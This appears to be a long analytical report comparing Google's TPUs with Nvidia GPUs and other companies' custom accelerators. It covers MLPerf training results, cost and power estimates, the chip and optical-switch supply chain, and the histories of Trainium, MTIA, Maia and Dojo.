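Much of Nvidia's stock of optimized code comes from people who don't work for Nvidia. In 2022 a group of academic researchers released FlashAttention, a CUDA kernel that computes attention in tiles so that a very large intermediate matrix is never written to main memory. XLA does something similar automatically when it fuses operations. PyTorch later adopted FlashAttention, which made it available to almost everyone who trains on GPUs. In 2025 DeepSeek published DeepEP, a library that speeds up the exchange of tokens between experts on Nvidia's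 hardware. At Google, the company's own engineers would normally do both kinds of work.

Outside developers work on whatever they need, and many companies keep their best kernels private. Nvidia also can't retune its customers' programs every day the way Google retunes its own. But Nvidia doesn't have to predict which ideas will matter, because researchers usually try new ones on GPUs first. TPU teams then have to port them, and the ported versions may fit the TPU badly, as the attention heads of 64 and 128 numbers showed.

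Nvidia's engineers also do a great deal of tuning. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), the company promises that Rubin will keep getting faster through software updates. Nvidia has already reported shorter training times on three benchmarks with a newer version of its software, though nobody has verified those reruns.

Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, describe software and a large developer ecosystem as Nvidia's historical moat. They also report that Google now works with the maintainers of PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang. If that continues, some of the same outside developers will improve TPUs too. CUDA is a serious counterexample to the claim that only a company with its own models can build a stack this good, since Nvidia built it largely by selling to people who had models, though this took nearly twenty years.

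### What MLPerf measures

MLPerf Training, organised by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the main public contest between training systems. It measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. Companies run each test several times, and the published result is the average after the fastest and slowest runs are dropped. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* estimates the remaining noise at very roughly 5% either way for most tests.

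Google has taken part in MLPerf Training irregularly. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) lists 20 organisations in the November 2025 round, and Google is not among them. MLCommons' *CORRECTION*, a reissued press release for version 6.0, includes Google among the 24 participants in June 2026. For version 6.1, in November 2026, Google (2026) published ten results, some on Ironwood and some on the Nvidia Blackwell GPUs that it rents to cloud customers, but none on TPU 8t.

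Nvidia's systems had the fastest time on all seven tests in version 6.1, and NVIDIA (2026) says that 80% of the entries in the closed division, where everyone trains the same model, ran on its hardware. Rubin won six of the tests in its first appearance. Nvidia won the seventh, DeepSeek-V3, with 10,240 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in GB300 NVL72 racks.

The table shows the runs that bear most directly on the comparison with TPUs. The chip-hours are calculated from the other columns.

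| Test | Round | Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0 | 8,192 Blackwell Ultra | 2.02 | 276 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1 | 1,024 Blackwell Ultra | 8.03 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1 | 1,024 Rubin | 4.14 | 71 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5 | 6.1 | 1,024 Rubin | 10.44 | 178 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5 | 6.1 | 640 Ironwood | 18.02 | 192 |

The last two rows come closest to a direct comparison. The test further trains Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on coding tasks. The model writes programs, a checker scores them, and the training rewards the ones that work. 东方财富网's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) reports Google's time and that the chips doing the training were waiting for less than 3% of it.

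Rubin finished much sooner than Ironwood, but on 60% more chips. It used only 7% fewer chip-hours, a difference about the size of the noise, although its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 3.8 times Ironwood's. This is a surprisingly good result for Google's older chip. Run size probably explains part of it. Large runs usually waste more chip time than small ones, so a Rubin run on 640 GPUs might have used noticeably fewer chip-hours. This kind of training also spends much of its time generating text, which rarely uses a chip's full arithmetic speed.

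In the DeepSeek-V3 rows, going from 1,024 to 8,192 Blackwell Ultra GPUs cut the training time by a factor of four but doubled the chip-hours, though the comparison is approximate because the rounds used different software. Nvidia reports much better scaling for Rubin over a smaller range, with more than 97% efficiency from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. The 256-GPU run spanned at least four racks and the 1,024-GPU run at least 15, so the slow links between racks reduced efficiency very little at that size.

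Rubin's gains over Blackwell Ultra were also smaller than its specifications suggest. Each Rubin GPU was twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six tests. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts Rubin's peak training speed at 3.5 times Blackwell's. Blackwell Ultra is somewhat faster than the original Blackwell, which explains some of the difference, and Rubin's software is new. Still, Rubin's real lead over TPU 8t is probably smaller than the 2.8× in the specification table.

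MLPerf barely tests recovery from failures, which is the hardest part of a frontier run and the area where Google's advantage over GPU runs looked strongest. Chips rarely break during a four-minute test. The Rubin entry for DeepSeek-V3 took 71 GPU-hours, whereas DeepSeek's full training run took about 2.8 million on its older GPUs.

No independent group has published a like-for-like training comparison between TPU 8t and Rubin, or between Ironwood and any Nvidia system. For MLPerf, Google and Nvidia each tuned their own entries and chose how many chips to use. SemiAnalysis's test of Ironwood covered only inference.

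### What developers have trained on each

Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and Anthropic trains Claude on a mix of chips that includes TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Meta trained Llama 3 on Nvidia GPUs, and OpenAI has trained its GPT models mostly on them. Both platforms have produced frontier models, but no one can tell from a finished model how much time or money the hardware saved.

Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* gives examples from several smaller developers. Cohere reports training three times as fast on Blackwell racks for its business software, and Midjourney trained version 8 of its image model on a Blackwell cluster. Thinking Machines Lab, which trains on Nvidia GPUs rented from Google Cloud, doubled its speed compared with the previous generation of GPUs. Both speedups are relative to other Nvidia systems, so they don't help a buyer choose between Nvidia and Google.

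### Is Nvidia already level, or ahead?

Nvidia has a good claim to match or beat Google on training time. It has the faster chip and the fastest published times, and frontier models have been trained on its hardware. Rubin is also on sale through cloud companies, while customers can't yet rent TPU 8t. Customers don't need Nvidia's own engineers to use the hardware at scale. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, set the 8,192-GPU time for DeepSeek-V3 in the June round, and no other entrant had run that test on more than 2,048 of the same GPUs.

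Google's defenders can answer that the cost of a given amount of training is a better measure than speed, because a company with enough money can nearly always finish sooner by buying more chips. Ironwood already has a cost advantage in inference. 卜 reports in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%* that, at Google's internal cost, Ironwood produced up to 77% more output per dollar than Nvidia's B200.

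The cost of training on the newest chips can be estimated only roughly. Google claims that TPU 8t gives up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar. TPU 8t's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic is also 2.7 times Ironwood's in 8-bit, which suggests Google expects an hour on either chip to cost about the same. By SemiAnalysis's figures, an hour on Ironwood costs a very large outside buyer $1.21.

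If so, and if both chips reach the same share of their peak, Rubin gives more 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as long as it costs less than about $3.36 an hour. For 16-bit arithmetic, it would have to cost less than about $1.54. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that even the older B300 costs $2.26 an hour, so the TPU would almost certainly be cheaper for 16-bit training. For 4-bit and 8-bit training, the answer depends on Rubin's price. The TPU compares better still if Google pays its internal cost instead of what a customer pays.

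Power may matter more than price to a company that can't get enough electricity. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of everything else. To match Rubin's performance per watt, a TPU 8t and its share of the hosts, network and cooling could use no more than 0.9 kilowatts in 4-bit arithmetic, or nearly 2 kilowatts in 16-bit. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt for the TPU 8t, but their table of specifications gives no power draw, so outsiders can't yet check the chip against either limit.

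## Which parts of the stack can a rival buy?

Nvidia took nearly twenty years to build its own network and software. A company starting today could buy many of the parts it needs, and Google buys much of what goes into a TPU pod.

| Part | Where Google gets it | What a rival can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip architecture | Its own engineers | Advice, but it has to make the main choices |
| Physical chip design | Broadcom and MediaTek | The same service from the same firms |
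| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | The same service, if TSMC has room |
| HBM | Outside memory makers | The same memory, or a newer generation |
| Host processors | Its own Axion design, and AMD for TPU 8tx | Standard processors from several makers |
| Optical switches | Its own design, with some bought parts | Complete switches from Lumentum, Coherent and others |
| Compiler and runtime | Its own engineers | XLA's open layers, which are free |

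### What a design partner does

Google's architects decide what a TPU computes and how, including the size of its matrix units, its on-chip memory and its network router. A design partner helps turn that plan into a chip a factory can make. The partner's engineers lay out billions of transistors and their wires and check that signals arrive on time. The partner also supplies ready-made circuits, especially those that send data off the chip at high speed, and often manages manufacturing and testing. Google and its partners don't disclose exactly how they divide the work.

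Broadcom was Google's only TPU partner from 2015 until December 2025, when MediaTek, best known for phone chips, joined it. Broadcom apparently handles TPU 8t and MediaTek TPU 8i, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya estimated that using both firms could cut the cost per chip by up to 30% compared with using Broadcom alone. Google can make suppliers compete for its business because it controls the architecture and orders in very large volumes. A start-up could hire either firm but would have much less bargaining power.

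Google still depends on Broadcom for more than chip design. In an April 2026 filing, Broadcom disclosed one agreement to develop and supply future TPUs and another to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

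Marvell, another chip designer, is joining the programme. Hart (2026), in *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*, reports that its chips will work alongside TPUs, handling jobs such as storage control and network traffic. The agreement includes a warrant for up to $12.2 billion of shares.

### Broadcom's other customers

Broadcom also develops accelerators with Meta and OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs.

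Custom-chip contracts normally let the customer keep its own logic and the design partner keep its reusable circuits. Under those terms, Broadcom could sell OpenAI a link circuit it had improved while working on TPUs, but not Google's matrix unit. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell who owns a particular circuit or whether Google has paid for exclusive use of any.

Google probably loses little by sharing Broadcom with OpenAI. Other companies had already adopted many of the main ideas behind TPUs without Broadcom's help. Broadcom's work also covers only the hardware, so OpenAI still needs its own compiler back end.

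### Factories, memory and racks

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produces both TPU 8t and 8i using its 3-nanometre processes. It also offers a packaging method called CoWoS, which mounts the processor and its HBM side by side on a shared base and connects them with thousands of short wires. Nvidia and AMD need the same kind of packaging for their accelerators.

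Tom's Hardware cites a report by the research firm TrendForce that MediaTek first booked 20,000 CoWoS wafers for TPUs and might take as many as 150,000 by 2027. If each wafer holds about 15 packages, that is a rise from 300,000 chips to more than two million. A new rival can ask TSMC for the same service, but TSMC has to build packaging lines before it can sell their capacity, so it has good reason to favour customers who commit early to large volumes.

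SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Google has no advantage in memory quality, since AMD's MI455X and Nvidia's Rubin both use a newer generation than TPU 8t. The MI455X also carries 432 GB, twice as much as TPU 8t. That makes it a better chip for large models, but each one uses more of a scarce component.

Racks and cooling are easier to buy. Google has used only liquid cooling for its training TPUs since TPU v3 in 2018, while other chip makers generally offer air-cooled versions too, as Jouppi and colleagues point out. Nvidia now sells complete liquid-cooled racks, so a company that buys GPUs doesn't need to develop its own cooling. A company with its own accelerator has more to do, because the cooling plates, power supply and cables have to fit its board.

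### Who sells optical switches

Suppliers of optical switches have improved since Google had to build its own. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) names Lumentum, a maker of lasers and other optical parts, as a supplier of the mirror system in Google's Palomar switch. Lumentum also sells complete switches.

Lumentum's R300 optical circuit switch has 300 ports, slightly more than the 288 per switch that an Ironwood-sized pod would need, so a rival could build a network of that size from off-the-shelf switches. Lumentum and Marvell demonstrated the R300 with Marvell's optical links and monitoring software at a trade show in March 2026 (Marvell, 2026). The demonstration showed that the parts work together, but not how they perform in a data center with thousands of accelerators.

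Other companies use different methods:

- Coherent steers light with liquid crystals instead of moving mirrors.
- Salience Labs, a start-up from the universities of Oxford and Münster, puts the whole switch on a silicon chip. Its first product has 32 ports, enough for only 16 cubes, or 1,024 chips, in Google's arrangement. It plans versions with 64 and 128.
- DiCon also showed a switch for AI data centres at the March trade show, according to SEMIVISION.

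Liquid crystals, like mirrors, take milliseconds to change a connection. Morgan (2026), in *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch*, puts the kind of on-chip switching Salience probably uses at under 300 microseconds. This is far too slow to direct individual packets, since a one-kilobyte packet crosses a 100 GB/s link in 10 nanoseconds, but it might be fast enough to change the network's shape between phases of a training step.

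Sales of optical circuit switches are growing from a low base. Lumentum earned more than $90 million from them in its 2026 fiscal year, according to Pulse 2.0's *Lumentum Cloud Transceiver Revenue Jumps More Than 173%*. At one point it had a backlog of more than $400 million, according to Lightwave's *Lumentum’s CEO says it’s beginning to unlock the massive potential of OCS*. It has three customers for the switches, and two account for most of the volume. Managers called raising production a "tightrope", according to Converge Digest's *Lumentum Revenue Soars 90% as AI Data Center Optics Drive Record Quarter*. A fourth large customer might therefore have to wait.

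In November 2026, Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum for $115 billion in shares. The companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2028 if regulators approve it, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Marvell Makes US$115 Billion Bet on Lumentum and AI Optics* (2026). Marvell would then design chips for Google's TPU systems and supply parts for Google's switches, while selling complete switches to Google's rivals.

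### Are optical switches still unique to TPUs?

Jouppi and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that, to the best of their knowledge, no other accelerator used optical circuit switches. But Lightelligence, a small Chinese company, had already announced LightSphere X, a group of GPUs connected through optical switches. Each tiny switch sits inside a transceiver, the module that converts electrical signals to light. Lightelligence won an award for LightSphere X at a Shanghai conference in 2025, according to its *Company Profile*.

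Lightelligence's *Lightsphere X* describes how each module can send its light out through an external port or loop it back inside the module. If eight servers stand in a row with fibres between neighbours, for example, the modules at the two ends can loop the light back to close the row into a ring without a central switch. If a job needs only the first four servers, the fourth server's module can loop the light back instead of the eighth's.

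*InfiniteHBD* (2025), a paper by researchers at Peking University, the AI company StepFun and Lightelligence, argues for putting switches in the transceivers instead of using Google's design. One reason it gives is that a single failure on TPU v4 takes a whole cube out of a job, whereas switches in the transceivers could let the job drop only the failed server.

In March 2026, Lightelligence and three partners, including the GPU maker Biren, announced a commercial version. They said it cut transmission delay by more than 90% compared with electrical switching. But Lightelligence is still tiny. It had 2025 revenue of 106 million yuan, about $15 million, and 1.4% of the Chinese market for optical links inside groups of accelerators, according to Caixin's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

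Huawei had 98.4% of that market, but its CloudMatrix384 system connects 384 accelerators using optical fibre and two layers of ordinary packet-switch chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists seven switch chips in each of the 48 servers and another 112 in separate racks, or 448 in all. That is more than one per accelerator, and four of the system's 16 racks hold only switches. A TPU v4 pod uses 48 optical switches for 4,096 chips. Huawei's extra hardware does have an advantage, because any server can send data to any other at full speed without passing it through the accelerators in between.

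Nvidia also keeps packet switches. In the standard Rubin design, NVLink stops at the rack. Counterpoint Research describes a version in which NVLink runs over optical fibre between eight racks and joins 576 GPUs, but the switches are still electronic. Nvidia could move to optical circuit switches with its Feynman generation, due in 2028, and it has signed a $2 billion agreement with Lumentum, but it hasn't announced such a design.

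Google's statement was too broad, because a rival product already existed when its engineers made it. Google's lead is in scale. It has run optical switches in pods of thousands of chips since TPU v4, while Lightelligence's installations appear to be still small, judging by its revenue.

### A shared alternative to ICI and NVLink

A rival could skip optical switches and buy a switched network like Nvidia's. Since Nvidia controls NVLink, other companies have tried to create an open equivalent. AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others founded the group behind UALink in 2024. Its first specification, published in April 2025, covers up to 1,024 accelerators connected through switches. Google has kept ICI for its own TPUs.

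Broadcom, another founder, has since promoted Ethernet for the same purpose. Ordinary Ethernet can drop packets when a switch is full, and the computers at each end have to detect the loss and resend them, which takes too long inside a tightly connected group. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026), a survey of the new protocols, covers two remedies. Credit-based flow control lets a sender transmit only when the receiver has room, and link-level retry makes each link resend damaged packets itself.

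UALink, Broadcom's version of Ethernet and Huawei's protocol can all deliver packets in strict order, or relax the order so that packets can spread over several paths. Huawei has also designed a network that sends data through neighbouring accelerators when a link breaks, much as Google does on TPUs.

UALink hardware lags behind its specification. AMD designed its Helios rack to carry UALink messages over Ethernet switches, which were easier to get than native UALink ones. Marvell's *Photonic Fabric™ Technology* promotes an optical network for use with the company's UALink and Ethernet products. Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum, Astera Labs and Corning demo 1060nm VCSEL-based PCIe-over-optics* describes an October 2026 demonstration of rack-scale optical links that used PCIe, the long-established standard for connecting parts inside a computer. Product pages and demonstrations don't show how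 well these networks would handle a long training run.

With a switched network, a rival would not have to match each model to a torus. But it would need more switch hardware and could connect fewer accelerators in one group, since even UALink's limit of 1,024 is about a ninth of an Ironwood pod.

Optical parts may become interchangeable sooner than networks do. In August 2026, engineers from AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI reported progress on OCI, a shared optical standard, according to The CODEW's *Networking Watch* (2026). Counterpoint Research explains that OCI covers lasers, connectors and electrical signals but lets each company run its own protocol over them. Nvidia will still run NVLink, so a rival that buys the same optical parts can't connect its chips to Nvidia's switches.

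### Hiring people from the TPU programme

Money can also buy some of Google's experience through the people who have it. Several have moved:

- Jonathan Ross, who helped start the TPU project, left Google in 2016 and founded Groq, which makes inference chips. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross.
- Richard Ho, a former leader of Google's TPU engineering, became OpenAI's head of hardware in 2023.
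- Reiner Pope and Mike Gunter, who had worked on TPU software and hardware at Google, founded MatX to design chips for language models.

After Ho's move, OpenAI had both a former leader of the TPU programme and Google's main design partner. Engineers can change jobs easily in California, where Google has its headquarters, because state law voids nearly all non-compete agreements, but they can't legally take designs or code with them. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets, including details of TPU systems.

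An engineer who leaves Google can legally take general know-how to a rival, such as which problems appear first in a pod of thousands of chips and which design ideas Google tried and dropped. That could save a new team years of mistakes. But much of Google's knowledge is in its test programs, failure records and tuning results, which stay behind and mostly apply only to TPUs. The paper on Google's compiler tuner has forty authors, and a rival that hired two or three of them would still have to rebuild most of the tool.

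## What happened when other companies built their own training chips?

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, OpenAI and Huawei have all designed their own accelerators, and several start-ups have tried to sell training chips on the open market. Useful points of comparison are how many chips each one's fast network joins, who writes the compiler and kernels, what work is certain to run on the chip, and whether anyone has trained a frontier model on it.

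Public accounts of these chip programmes are biased in both directions, because companies announce their chips when things go well and journalists mostly hear from unnamed employees when a programme is in trouble.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon announced its first Trainium chip in December 2020 and rents out the chips through its cloud business, AWS. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), of SemiAnalysis, judged that AWS's first-generation Trainium machines had not been competitive for training or running frontier models.

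Trainium2 did far better, largely because of Anthropic. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest $1.25 billion in Anthropic, with an option to go up to $4 billion. It added another $4 billion in November 2024, when Anthropic named AWS its main training partner. In October 2025, AWS put Project Rainier into service, a cluster of about 500,000 Trainium2 chips (Constellation Research, *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic*, 2025). Amazon says the cluster has more than five times the computing power Anthropic used to train its earlier models, and that Claude now runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips.

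Amazon's Trainium2 is much slower than the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems. It reaches 667 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, against 2,500 for each of those GPUs, and reads its memory at 2,900 GB/s, against 8,000. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues argue in *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (2025) that Anthropic chose Trainium2 because it offers more memory bandwidth per dollar. Anthropic relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which is usually limited more by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic speed.

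The network for Amazon's Trainium2 resembles one small piece of a TPU pod. Sixteen chips form a 4×4 torus in half a rack, and cables join four of these into a 4×4×4 torus across two racks. Google's TPU cube has the same number of chips in the same shape. But Amazon had no optical switches to join its cubes, so the fast network ended at 64 chips.

Amazon added switches between the chips with Trainium3, which went on general release in December 2025. Up to 144 chips now share one group. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) explains that mixture-of-experts models run faster and get more performance per dollar on a switched network than on a torus. Amazon started with PCIe switches that it could buy quickly and planned to move to UALink later. Some versions include a spare tray of switches so that technicians can replace a tray while the rack is working, whereas operators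 of Nvidia's racks have to clear all the jobs first.

Inside a group, each Trainium3 can send 1,200 GB/s in each direction, about the same as a TPU 8t. Outside it, most Trainium3 racks give each chip 200 gigabits per second, or 25 GB/s. A group of 144 chips has 20.7 TB of memory, enough for one copy of the trillion-weight model used earlier to compare TPU 8t with Rubin. If 16 groups each hold a copy, every chip has to combine its 28 GB share of the gradients with the shares of 15 other chips. At 25 GB/s this takes about 2.2 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds on Rubin and 0.31 on TPU 8t. Trainium3 also does its arithmetic more slowly, so each step is longer and the delay matters less than those ratios suggest. A faster version of the outer network would halve the delay. Even so, Amazon's network is least suited to training one very large model across many groups.

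Amazon's graph compiler builds on XLA, and Amazon added its own kernel language, NKI. Anthropic writes all its Trainium kernels in NKI and runs Claude with its own inference program, so Amazon's biggest customer could use the chips before Amazon finished its software. Other developers had a harder time. Expert programmers like to control a chip's cores singly or in pairs, but most researchers want the software to present all the cores as one large core, as XLA did with TPU v4. Trainium3 launched without the single-core option, which Amazon expected to add in mid-2026. Amazon also planned to publish most of its software, beginning with a native PyTorch connection and the NKI compiler.

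Amazon also had hardware delays. According to Patel and colleagues, Marvell, its design partner for Trainium2, took far too long and had trouble with the part that connects the processor to its memory. Another design firm, Alchip, helped and then won the job of laying out Trainium3. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also mention problems assembling Trainium2 systems, which they consider normal for a new machine.

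Amazon says Anthropic uses Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips, to build and deploy Claude, and Constellation Research reports that this includes training. But Anthropic also trains on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and neither Amazon nor Anthropic has said which chips ran which stages of which Claude models. Trainium2 is better suited to reinforcement learning than to pretraining, the long initial run on huge amounts of text, so it may have done much of the reinforcement learning and little of the pretraining. Even then, it would be the most successful training chip from any company that copied Google's strategy of building its own.

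Amazon is improving its Trainium chips quickly. At its conference in December 2026, it said that Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, would have ten times Trainium3's computing speed, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory. A year earlier, its targets were six times the speed and four times the bandwidth, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive as saying that the tenfold figure is for 4-bit arithmetic. Trainium3 runs 4-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit. If Trainium4 runs 4-bit twice as fast as 8-bit, as most new chips do, it will be five times as fast as Trainium3 in 8-bit arithmetic.

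Trainium4's fast network will join up to 1,152 chips, eight times as many as Trainium3's and an eighth of an Ironwood pod. Amazon is building spare parts into the system so that long training jobs can keep running. Amazon also used groups of AI agents to run hundreds of experiments on the chip's power use, which cut months of circuit work to less than a week and made one important training circuit 30% more efficient.

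Amazon hasn't bet only on its own chips. AWS plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, Haranas reports.

### Can one outside customer replace internal use?

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that Anthropic gets the same benefit from co-design as Google DeepMind does, without owning a chip company, and that Amazon gets it without owning a frontier model. They expected Anthropic to use far more Trainium2 than Amazon's own services did, and they report that Anthropic takes part in all of Trainium's design decisions. They write that "Trainium2 is converging toward an Anthropic custom-silicon program." The trade press also describes Trainium3 as a collaboration with Anthropic (Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*).

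Anthropic can't have had much say in Trainium2's basic design, because a chip takes about two years to design and Amazon first invested in Anthropic in September 2023, two months before unveiling Trainium2. It could influence how Amazon assembled the chips, and most Trainium2 production went into the 64-chip system because Anthropic wanted that version. Trainium3 is the first generation that Anthropic could have shaped from near the beginning. Its move from a torus network to a switched one is the kind of change a developer of large mixture-of-experts models might ask for.

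Besides providing demand for Trainium, Anthropic wrote its own kernels and inference software for the chip, work that Google employees do for TPUs. Very few companies could do this. If a chip maker's committed customer expects finished software, the chip maker still has to build the compiler and kernels itself.

Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic is also less secure than Google's internal use of TPUs. Google can require its teams to use TPUs, but Anthropic can move work from Trainium to TPUs or GPUs. Amazon's investment gives Anthropic a reason to stay, though Google has also invested in Anthropic.

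Amazon now has the beginnings of an internal workload as well. In December 2026 it released Ergo, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion weights. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Ergo generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3, more than twice as fast as similar models usually run, though this measures inference speed, not training speed. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon also plans to sell Trainium3 outside its own cloud from 2027. They think the chip has "finally proven itself" because it beat Nvidia's GB300 on performance per dollar in inference tests.

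### Meta's MTIA

Meta had plenty of work for its own chips, since it runs recommendation models for billions of users and trains its own language models. Its chip programme, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), began with the recommendation models.

Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Meta announced four new chips to deploy by the end of 2027, while continuing to buy chips from others. MTIA 300, which was already in use, was built mainly to train ranking and recommendation models, so Meta does train on its own chips, but not models like Gemini or Claude. MTIA 400 covers both recommendation and generative AI, and MTIA 450 and 500 are for running generative models. At Meta, as at Google, models change faster than chips. To keep up, according to StorageReview, Meta reuses pieces of each design and puts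 three of the four chips into the same racks, so that each new one can go straight into service.

The fast network on Meta's MTIA chips connects relatively few chips. MTIA 300's network joins 16 chips, and each chip has twelve 800-gigabit network controllers in its package, according to XPU.pub. Together they provide 1,200 GB/s, the same as a Trainium3. MTIA 400's network joins 72 chips in a rack, the same number as Nvidia's. Converge Digest reports that MTIA 300 also has special circuits for collective operations and does some of the adding close to memory. For software, Meta connects MTIA to PyTorch and generates kernels with Triton, an open-source language that also works on GPUs.

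Meta has long wanted a chip for training generative models too, but a press report carried by LexisNexis says it has struggled to make one. Yee Jiun Song, the vice president in charge of the chips, said in the same report that demand for inference was "exploding" and that Meta was concentrating on it for now.

*Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. Meta spent more than $2.5 billion on Rivos, a start-up whose cores work more like Nvidia's and so are easier for most developers to program. It planned to use them in a chip called Olympus, but cancelled Olympus because the design was too ambitious and the software was far from ready. A replacement, Phoebe, is due to go to the factory in 2028, though some employees expect Meta to cancel that too. In the meantime, Meta is keeping its older architecture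 through MTIA 600.

Ma and colleagues blame Meta's management. Meta reviews its staff every six months and cuts the lowest-ranked, which rewards quick, visible projects over a chip that takes years. When Meta's plans change, suppliers that lose orders give its next design less priority. About 30% of the engineers who came from Rivos lost their jobs in recent layoffs. Most of this comes from unnamed current and former employees. The article was written to argue for change, so it probably leaves out some of what went right.

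One of their examples shows that an internal workload can lead a company to buy hardware that suits its other work less well. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted every system to serve both generative AI and Meta's older workload, recommendation. The recommendation teams needed more ordinary processors per GPU, so Meta ordered a special version of Nvidia's GB200 rack with twice as many. SemiAnalysis estimated that it cost 14% more to own than the standard rack, and the language-model teams got no use out of the extra processors. Google faced the same conflict and met its recommendation teams' needs with its small SparseCores.

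### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. According to a press report carried by BeBeez, the chip ran none of the company's AI services because Microsoft had designed it for image processing before generative AI took off, and employees used it only for their own training. Microsoft also planned a chip for training models but reportedly scrapped it in early 2024.

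Microsoft's next chip, code-named Braga, slipped from 2025 to 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025) reports a delay of at least six months and says that people involved expected the chip to fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell. According to The Decoder, the delay reportedly arose because Microsoft added features during development at the request of OpenAI, then its closest partner, and these made the chip unstable in simulation. Managers also reportedly refused to move the design deadline, the pressure on engineers grew, and a number of them resigned.

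Outside influence appears to have helped Trainium but seems to have hurt here. OpenAI was a large Microsoft cloud customer, but it asked for changes to a chip it didn't depend on, since it could run everything on Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic had a much larger stake in getting Trainium right. The story also comes from one set of unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

Microsoft (2026) introduced Braga in January 2026 as Maia 200, an inference chip. It does more than 5 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, slightly more than Ironwood. Four chips on a tray connect directly to one another, and standard Ethernet can link up to 6,144 chips, about two-thirds as many as in an Ironwood pod. Its software tools include PyTorch and Triton, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence*.

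In theory, such a network could support a large training job, but Microsoft hasn't reported training a large model from scratch on Maia. According to Microsoft's *Maia 200*, the chip will run models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the company's own model team will use it to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning. Some of the work of developing a new model therefore runs on Maia, as it does on Trainium. Microsoft claims the chip delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had. By September 2026, Anthropic was reportedly discussing renting Maia servers (IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*), which would give Microsoft an outside frontier developer too.

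### Tesla's Dojo

Dojo had the narrowest purpose of these projects. Tesla wanted a supercomputer to train the networks that drive its cars, and later its Optimus robot, on video from its own vehicles. It presented its chip, the D1, in 2021. Each tile held 25 D1s, with very fast connections between neighbouring chips, and Tesla planned systems of 3,000 chips. Each chip had 354 small cores with their own memory and no caches, so the compiler, which Tesla wrote itself, had to move all the data.

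The first Dojo ended up using both D1 chips and Nvidia GPUs. Meanwhile, Tesla built a much larger cluster in Texas using only Nvidia GPUs. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Tesla had shut Dojo down and disbanded the team, and that its leader, Peter Bannon, was leaving (The Decoder). Jacobs reports in *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown, pivots to "space-based AI compute"* that about twenty engineers had already left.

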